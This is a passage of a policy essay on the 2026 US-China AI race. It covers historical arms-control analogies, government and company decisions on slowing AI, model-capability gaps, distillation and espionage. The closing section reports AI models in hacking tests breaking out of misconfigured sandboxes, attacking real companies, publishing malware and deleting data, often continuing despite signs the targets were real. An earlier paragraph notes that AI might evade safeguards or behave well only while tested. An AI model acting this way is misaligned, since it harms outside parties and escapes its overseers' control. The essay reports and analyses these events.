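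Danzig expects superiority to make accidents more likely. New military technologies are complicated and opaque, and they affect one another in ways that nobody has seen before. Rivals then copy them, usually soon, and often with less money and less concern for safety. Each copy adds more systems that can fail or interact badly. A leader that invents faster therefore has to live with more of other people's mistakes as well as its own. (Danzig uses "loss of control" more broadly than most writers on AI do, to include a pathogen or computer virus that somebody releases by accident.)

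He has little faith in keeping "humans in the loop", because at Goldsboro the crew had set the switches correctly and the crash still triggered steps that were supposed to require a person. He would rather the military assume that accidents will happen, plan for them, and design systems from the start to fail less badly and recover sooner. He also thinks the United States must help its opponents keep control of their own systems, through agreed reporting, shared controls and common emergency plans.

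But Danzig also says nobody can reliably estimate these risks, so a government can't use his argument to decide how much superiority to give up for a given gain in safety. An advocate of primacy could agree with all of it and ask only for better emergency plans. Still, his argument refutes the idea that a country becomes safe just by being ahead.

### A treaty the Soviet Union broke

The strongest historical evidence for distrusting a rival comes from biological weapons. The United States renounced them in November 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles. Britain proposed a treaty with on-site inspections, but Soviet and American negotiators removed the inspections. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and more than a hundred countries eventually joined.

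In late 1971, just before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their own biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them within a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, calls the programme by far the largest of its kind that any country has undertaken.

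An American deception campaign gave the Soviets a reason to think America was cheating, but after interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected their decision. After November 1969, a double agent passed on messages that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The White House and the CIA learned of the messages only in 1971. Soviet spies also never found an American programme. This wasn't a trust dilemma, because the Soviet Union sped up its programme even though America had stopped.

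Western governments got their best evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme from the director of a major Soviet laboratory, who defected in October 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to end the programme as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it, although his own military was also lying to him. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, promised to abolish it but left the same officials in charge. Talks on inspecting the military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

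People who doubt that China would keep an AI agreement can cite Soviet cheating as a precedent. But the United States survived nearly two decades of that cheating without great harm. The Soviet weapons threatened Europe and China but could not reach the American mainland outside Alaska, and America still had its nuclear deterrent. In Robert Jervis' terms, it could afford to be cheated. A country that gave up superintelligence while a rival secretly built it might not escape great harm.

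### How far the analogies hold

The most direct objection to these comparisons is that AI isn't a weapon. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares it to electricity or the combustion engine, which changed war by making other things possible. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denies that there is an AI arms race. But it warns, as Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh do, that merely believing in a race can lead people to cut corners on safety. The missile gap is a precedent, since a false belief that the Soviets were ahead affected what America built.

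Companies, not governments, build the most powerful AI. Groves could order a laboratory to close, but an American president has to persuade or compel several rival firms. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) therefore describes two races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and likens the companies to Mafia families fighting over a new market. He wants the companies to agree to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He thinks American companies would have less need to be ruthless if the superpowers competed more calmly. That may be too hopeful, because the companies would still be competing for customers.

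AI is also easier to copy than a bomb. The American atomic monopoly lasted from August 1945 to August 1949. Ferguson thinks America has entered a similar period with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is extremely good at finding security flaws, but he cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match it within 6 to 18 months. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* puts America's overall lead in AI at two to three months. Even with a four-year monopoly, the United States didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. But Ferguson credits American leaders with great restraint in those years, so the monopoly doesn't show what a less restrained government could have done.

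A Cipher Brief article accuses Washington of refighting the Cold War. It argues that no single threshold in AI confers a permanent advantage, so spreading good models through the economy matters more than building the best one first. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would say the article assumes that no such threshold exists, which is the main question. The article also takes its own preferred precedent, the arms control agreements with the Soviet Union, from the Cold War, so its complaint is that Washington has chosen the wrong part of that history.

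Ferguson's nuclear analogy, which he calls "admittedly imperfect", is hard to reconcile with his own advice. He wants America and China to reach an agreement on AI promptly, and argues that China needs one because it is behind and might fear an American cyberattack. Without one, he warns, China may move to control Taiwan and its chip factories. But he also writes that the Soviets weren't ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. If China behaves as the Soviet Union did, an American lead will delay an agreement.

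The largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI may act by itself. Loss of control in the nuclear age meant accidents, theft and unauthorised use, which engineers could study by taking wreckage apart. An AI system might look for ways around its safeguards or hide faults from its engineers, which a bomb or a B-52 cannot do. If it understood that it was being tested, it could behave well until the tests were over. The nuclear record may therefore make AI safety look easier than it is, even though nuclear safety took engineers decades.

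### Evidence about rivals

In these cases, Americans both overestimated and underestimated their rivals. They feared a German atomic bomb and a Soviet missile lead, neither of which existed, and failed for years to grasp the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. They would repeat the first mistake by assuming the worst about China, and risk repeating the second by trusting its assurances.

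In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are right. Sarah Kreps argues that the uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one. The missile gap supports her claim about the danger of uncertainty but not her claim about speed. Photographs revealed how many missiles the Soviets had, which building American missiles faster would not have done.

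AI is harder to inspect than missiles but easier than biological weapons. A huge data centre is as visible from space as a missile site, but its purpose may be as hard to establish as that of a Soviet plant that could make either vaccines or weapons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would require military AI to carry verifiable watermarks or run on distinct hardware, and reward compliance with access to lucrative markets. This would help inspectors tell declared military systems from civilian ones, but the Soviet weapons programme was a problem because it was undeclared.

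The other difficulty is how long detection can take. Nearly 18 years passed between the Soviet decision to expand and the defection that exposed it. America could wait because its security didn't depend on the treaty. A state that joined an AI agreement would need either a way to discover a secret project within months or defences that would hold until the project was discovered.

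## What governments and companies did in 2026 when speed and caution conflicted

If the pressure to race is strong, it should show in decisions about precautions that would slow a government or company down. American officials and companies made several such decisions in 2026. President Trump cited the lead over China when he rejected precautions, but OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their own training for safety reasons.

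### The order Trump put off signing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model and said the model's ability to find security flaws made it too dangerous to release to the public. The White House then drafted an executive order to give the government early access to such models. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but called off the signing. He said America was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to "do anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (Binary Breakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026).

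Twelve days later he signed a milder version, Executive Order 14409. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the earlier draft had proposed 90 days of access before release, and the signed order cut this to 30. David Sacks, who had left the White House staff but still advised the president, won the shorter period. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that he also kept the scheme voluntary when others in the discussions wanted it mandatory.

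*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a scheme in which agencies design a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A company with such a model may let the government use it for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together so that hospitals, banks and similar organizations can fix their weaknesses first.

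The test covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help design a pathogen would fall outside the scheme. The executive order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing requirement. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) overstates this by saying that the order forbids agencies to require licences for AI models. Congress could still create a licensing requirement.

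According to Binary Breakaway, the main change was that the first version would have had the government vet models for national security risks, while the second only gives it access to them. That exaggerates the difference a little, because the classified test is a form of evaluation. But participation is voluntary, and outsiders can't easily see how the scheme works. In August, just after the 60-day deadline for designing it, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) still called it "secretive".

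A 90-day window might not have reduced America's lead by much. The window delays a model's release, but the company can keep using the model for its own research and train the next one while officials examine it. Chinese laboratories that train on the outputs of American models would also have to wait. The main cost would be lost sales, which might amount to up to three months of revenue from a finished model, or less if the government's tests ran alongside the company's own.

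The 90-day window looks much worse to someone who defines winning as market share, as Sacks does, than to someone who measures the lead in months of model capability, though advocates of speed can reply that revenue pays for the chips that train the next model.

The order is also evidence that the race doesn't always prevent precautions. PPC Land points out that it rests on the same idea as the Biden order Trump had revoked, that the government should see powerful models before the public does. The Trump administration was committed to dominance, but it returned to that idea after a model alarmed it.

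### The September call to slow down

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories work at the companies that are competing, so their testimony about how the pressure feels is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the pressure comes from China and how much from domestic competitors.

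Dario Amodei made his own call for a slowdown on September 12. Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each company gives outside evaluators, working inside it, roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever others did.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult and would need the government's help.
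- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

Reporters asked Trump about the idea the next day, at his golf resort in Ireland. He replied that "whoever wins AI wins", which became the best-known line of the debate. According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), he also accepted that some regulation was necessary but didn't describe any. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

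Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in AI helps with safety only if the leader uses some of it to be cautious, and Trump declined to do roughly that.

We can't tell from his answer how much the race influenced him, because someone who believes the dangers won't happen has no reason to slow down even if China has no AI at all. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies considered the warnings overblown or self-serving, so the lead over China was only one of several reasons to refuse.

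Amodei was open to a charge of self-interest because he asked for a slowdown while his company was ahead, and a slowdown might help a leader stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was beating OpenAI, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf still agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and he did not conclude that the industry should continue at full speed. He objected to letting the companies police themselves.

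### An accord without enforcement

Letting companies police themselves is close to what the White House chose. On September 29 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on AI safety. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list its six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the accord isn't specifically about machines that outclass people.)

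Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits, and scrutiny by each company's board. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said at the White House that the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended.

Audits can find problems that a company's own staff have missed or would rather not mention. But an audit slows a company down only if someone acts on a bad result, and the accord leaves that to the company. The last layer has the same weakness, because directors answer to shareholders, who lose money when a release is late. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

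Vice President Vance presented the accord's voluntary nature as a virtue, praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). According to Open Magazine, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, a step that would change its value considerably. Even without legal force, the accord may have spread one good practice. Amodei wrote in November that it had encouraged steps across the industry similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had accepted on its own.

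### Talks with China

Xi Jinping had visited the White House five days before the accord. After the visit, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They would also open a communication channel for AI incidents, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pursued in talks before the summit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

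Such a channel could help one government quickly and believably explain an accident that the other might mistake for an attack. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, Beijing might think the United States was attacking, much as people in the 1960s might have taken a bomber crash for the start of a nuclear war. However, the governments didn't say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

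The channel also doesn't slow either country down, so it is only a light test of the incentive to race. The US government was much warier of going further. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". By early October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026), so it is hard to say what he expected the dialogue to achieve.

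China had its own reasons for suspicion, according to two American analysts cited by The News International. Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council said Chinese state media had accused Amodei of following a "cold war playbook". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Americans had tied safety so closely to export controls that China was reluctant to discuss either. Amodei's plan also ties the two together, since it would keep the export controls in place.

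In November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, and agreed that people must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side had explained how this would work, and that Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies at the time.

Keeping this promise could slow the two armies down, and military planners in both countries put a high value on speed. But each side can decide for itself which decisions count as "major." An outsider would also find it very hard to tell whether a person had really considered a strike or had just approved whatever the machine suggested.

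### Why a binding deal is unlikely now

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and previously worked on arms control with Russia, argues that a US-China agreement to govern AI development is "exceedingly unlikely" at present, though he accepts that the two countries will eventually need one. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he writes that American laboratories are six months to a year ahead and that China still believes it can overtake them. Both governments regard leadership in AI as vital and reducing its risks as important but secondary.

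His evidence is the history of Soviet–American treaties. Most were made when the two sides were about equal, and kept the sides that way. SALT II and START, for example, set the same limits on both sides' missiles and bombers. SALT I, in 1972, let the Soviet Union keep more missiles but didn't limit the number of warheads per missile, where America was ahead. The two countries agreed to limit nuclear tests only after each had carried out a great many.

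The exception is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the United States had a large advantage. McGuire says Mikhail Gorbachev accepted these terms because he had decided his country couldn't afford to continue the arms race. McGuire finds no case in which a leading state gave up its overall advantage in a vital technology, or in which a state that was behind accepted limits before concluding that it had lost. He therefore wants the United States to first convince China that it can't catch up.

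McGuire's argument is a good reason not to expect a treaty next year, and it explains why the September summit produced a dialogue and a telephone line rather than a treaty. It is a weaker guide to what the United States should do, because his cases involve only one pair of countries and a handful of treaties. Most of those treaties came about through equality between the two sides, and only the last phase of the Cold War supports the route he prefers, in which one side gives up. An American lead of six to twelve months might prevent equality but still be too small to make China give up.

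The route he prefers may also be slow. The Soviet Union gave up only after four decades of nuclear competition, but Amodei fears that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within a year. If he is right, the danger may come well before China concludes that it has lost.

However, McGuire's history concerns weapons that couldn't act by themselves. If both governments believed they might lose control of their AI systems, each would have a reason to accept limits, whoever was ahead. In 2026 neither government seems to have held that belief strongly enough to act on it.

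### Two companies that slowed down

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the pause, OpenAI signed the White House accord, in which its leaders promised to oversee their models.

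The stop lasted only 11 days, but it had a clear cause and ended with new controls in place. A company racing carefully would also take this kind of precaution, because it may lose much more time later if it can't contain its models.

On November 30 Amodei announced a longer delay at Anthropic. The company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) also reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related work.

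*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, but about half of a three-month lead over another American company. By his figures, then, the pause risked Anthropic's position against OpenAI more than America's position against China.

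Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think the delay will barely postpone the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland reports that their model's median estimate is two to three days, though they suspect this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so starting one large training run late doesn't hold up most of the work.

The two descriptions are compatible. Customers may get the next model six weeks late, which is expensive for a company, while AI research as a whole loses a few days. But if the forecasters are right, the delay says less about restraint than it seems to. Anthropic gave up some commercial advantage and hardly any progress towards more dangerous models. (The estimate covers the late training run, not the transfer of staff, which could slow the company more.)

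An advocate of American primacy should probably approve of the delay. Suppose theft of the new model would erase a six-month American lead. If the delay shortens that lead by six weeks, better security must reduce the chance of theft by about 23 percentage points to justify it. If the delay shortens the lead by three days, a reduction of less than two points is enough.

### Amodei's November proposals

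The essay that announced the delay also proposed a law for frontier AI. Amodei rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he wanted the government to be able to slow companies down. The law would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that, under the law, the government could also block the training or use of models that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

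His most unusual proposal is to limit how fast AI can be used to improve AI. A company that finished a model much more capable than earlier ones would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next generation. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own as an experiment.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is longer than the waiting period because each new generation of AI has to wait again, but it isn't much longer because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

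Lifland gets broadly similar results, estimating that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The two estimates come from the same family of models, so they don't confirm each other. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

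Critics of the plan disagreed about whether it went too far or not far enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and accused Amodei of proposing to slow to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revised the 50 to 85. Sacks thought the plan went too far and called it "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has bent the rules to suit itself, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

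Regulatory capture is a real danger, because rich companies can afford audits that would ruin a small one. But the objection is weaker against a rule confined to frontier models, which would apply only to a few companies that already spend enormous sums. The plan's waiting period would bind the company with the best new model most tightly and give its rivals time to catch up, so self-interest doesn't easily explain why a leader would ask for it. Sacks' complaint is more convincing about embedded evaluators, because Anthropic already has them and a law requiring them would impose new costs mostly on other companies.

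### How much the race explains

The table sets the main decisions side by side, with the reasons that the people who made them gave in public.

| 2026 | Precaution | Outcome | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Holding back a dangerous model | Anthropic kept Mythos from the public | Risk of cyberattacks |
| May 21 | 90 days of government access | Trump called off the signing | Lead over China |
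| June 2 | Up to 30 days of access, if companies agree | Trump signed | National security |
| September 13 | Slower AI development | Trump declined | Lead over China, and dangers that "won't happen" |
| September 20 | Pause in frontier training | OpenAI stopped for 11 days | A model had gained internet access |
| September 29 | Controls, audits and board oversight | Six companies agreed | Public confidence |
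| November | Late start to pretraining | Anthropic waited at least six weeks | Higher standard of safety |

The rejected measures all came from the government or needed its help, while Trump's officials accepted precautions that were voluntary for companies. This pattern fits a dislike of regulation at least as well as a fear of losing to China. If fear of China were the whole explanation, it should have counted against the companies' delays as much as against the government's rules, because a six-week delay at Anthropic shortens the American lead whoever orders it. Executive Order 14409 itself credits America's lead partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

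The two motives are hard to separate, however. A company can end a voluntary delay on the day a rival catches up, while a rule may take Congress or the courts months to remove. Someone who cared only about the race might prefer voluntary measures for that reason. Kratsios' remark about global governance is better evidence that dislike of rules matters independently. An agreement that slowed China as much as America wouldn't obviously cost America its lead, yet he objected to the idea of international control itself. (He might also have doubted that China would comply.)

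Commercial pressure clearly had some influence too. The first version of the June order was dropped after companies complained, and Sacks, who helped weaken it, is a venture capitalist. Competition can also undermine one company's restraint. According to Defense One, OpenAI had released its own model with sophisticated hacking abilities, GPT-5.5-Cyber, by the time Trump signed the order. That was within about two months of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, though the two models may not have been equally dangerous.

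Commercial pressure can also favour caution. Amodei writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, those companies take more interest in the practice. If that is right, caution can help a company compete for talent.

Governments and companies seem to have responded more to visible danger than to argument. Trump's order followed Mythos, and OpenAI's pause followed a containment failure. Garekar judged in September that significant legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a major incident. Anthropic's delay is the exception, if Amodei is right that no incident caused it. The general pattern fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms race when the danger seems low.

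None of the companies' delays was longer than the few months that usually separate the leading American laboratories. The delays show that a company in a race can take some precautions, but nobody in 2026 had to choose between a precaution and certain defeat. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were worried about that choice and asked for tools to slow everyone down together, so that no company would have to make it alone.

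## Whether a lead can be kept without security and reliable control

The critics' central claim is that racing regardless of the risks destroys the conditions for keeping a lead. By late 2026 there was enough evidence to test part of it. Several groups had measured how far Chinese models trailed American ones, American agencies had accused Chinese companies of copying American models on a huge scale, and American models had broken into real companies' computers during tests.

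### How long the lead is

In December 2026 the best Chinese model that anyone could download was about three months behind the American frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by counting how long ago a publicly available closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, first matched each major open-weight model's score on a combined index of AI tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because another 29 days had passed.

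The gap was shorter for paying customers. Moonshot began selling access to the model on October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). By Raschka's method, that was 52 days after an American model first reached the same level. China is ahead among open-weight models, since the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier.

Most other measurements give a longer American lead. Epoch AI, a research group, compares models on its own index. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests Chinese models itself. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers only hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses results from 17 tests, eight of them private.

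| Source | Models compared with the frontier | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 on average |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models, hacking only, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on public tests | 4 to 6 |
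| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on private tests | 8 to 10 |

Even for a single model, the measured gap depends on the test. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier. UK AISI found it five months behind on short hacking tasks, but on a long simulated attack it did worse than an American model seven months older. Private tests may show a longer gap because developers can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen.

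Percentages can also make a lead look smaller than it is. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models, but the smallest gap Epoch AI had found since 2023 was four months. On any of these measures, the current lead in released models is well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wanted.

### How fast rivals catch up

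Hacking is the skill with the best public evidence. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts in July 2026 thought Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Three days later the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which assessed the model less favourably.

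The testers had K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models got past step 28. In a second test, on 41 known flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of its target. The best American models did so about half the time.

But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought was probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June, had reached only step 11 on average. Open-weight models improved a good deal in a month but remained far behind.

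They are also cheap. UK AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A rival could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts don't help if a model can't do a step at all, but they would help a state that needs only one of many attacks to succeed.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The American lead may therefore be longer than any of these estimates, though Chinese companies may also be holding models back. A government can benefit from the extra months only if it keeps the unreleased models secure and is willing to use them.

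### Copying a model by asking it questions

American officials attribute much of China's progress to distillation, or training on American models' outputs. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said it made development much faster and cheaper.

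The agencies named the models that the companies had copied, but their list for DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. They wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and neither American model came out before August of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, in which case their dates are wrong.

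They also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when K3 came out, so the data could have affected only the last part of K3's training. That part can matter a lot, and the agencies say Moonshot had copied older American models too. Still, the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 explains most of what K3 can do.

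Moonshot attributes K3's progress to its own design work. The Chinese commentator She Zongming (佘, 2026) points out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3.1 Pro was better than K3 even though Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation in the meantime. This is some evidence of Moonshot's independent skill, but outsiders don't know how well the defences worked.

The Decoder, on the other hand, thought K3's poor hacking results supported the accusation. One possible reason is that American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on their answers would learn little about it. But a company that had copied nothing might get the same results if it had not worked on hacking.

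Moonshot may well have designed its own model and also saved time by copying, but nobody has published a good estimate of how much time. Copying may have kept Chinese companies close behind, but it hasn't put them ahead. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

### Theft and espionage

Stealing a model's weights would be much more damaging than distillation, because the thief would get the whole model at once. No frontier company has publicly reported that a foreign state stole its weights, but people have stolen other AI secrets. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

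Researchers carried out the best-known intrusion of 2026. In October the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached some sales, personnel and IT information, including pay details and internal messages, but said they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk.

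According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company shut off the access the same day.

By Anthropic's account, the most valuable things stayed safe, but pay records and private messages could help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to bribe or threaten. If Aschenbrenner is right that the key recipes for AGI would fit into an hour's phone call, a spy who reads the right messages might not need to steal the weights.

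A state could also try much harder than a start-up. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a company's weights and concluded that protecting weights from the most capable attackers would require much more investment over the following years. If Mahmood is right that no major AI company could yet stop a sophisticated state, the absence of known thefts may only mean that states haven't tried very hard, or that they succeeded unnoticed.

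Withholding a model prevents outsiders from distilling it but makes theft more rewarding. The more of its lead a country keeps secret, the more that lead depends on good security. Suppose America's public models are three months ahead of China's and its secret ones are nine months ahead. A Chinese company that copied the public models perfectly would gain three months, while one that stole the secret weights would gain nine.

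### Tests that reached real targets

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

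In September Anthropic published a detailed assessment, by which time it had found a fourth case. In all four, the model was doing a hacking exercise that an outside partner had built. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but someone had set up the exercise wrongly and left it connected. The results varied:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then got into a security company's database.
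- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other people's accounts, but stopped when it realised they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and couldn't.

Anthropic at first thought these cases were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless about possible harm. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model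 may have stopped by chance, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos saw the first incidents disclosed mainly as containment failures that ordinary security practice could have prevented. Anthropic agrees that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet.

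Containment alone isn't enough, though, because many useful systems need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

These incidents were much milder than the loss of control that critics of racing fear. Anthropic found no sign that the models worked together, hid what they had done, or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. People could have stopped the models, but nobody knew what was happening. One incident happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

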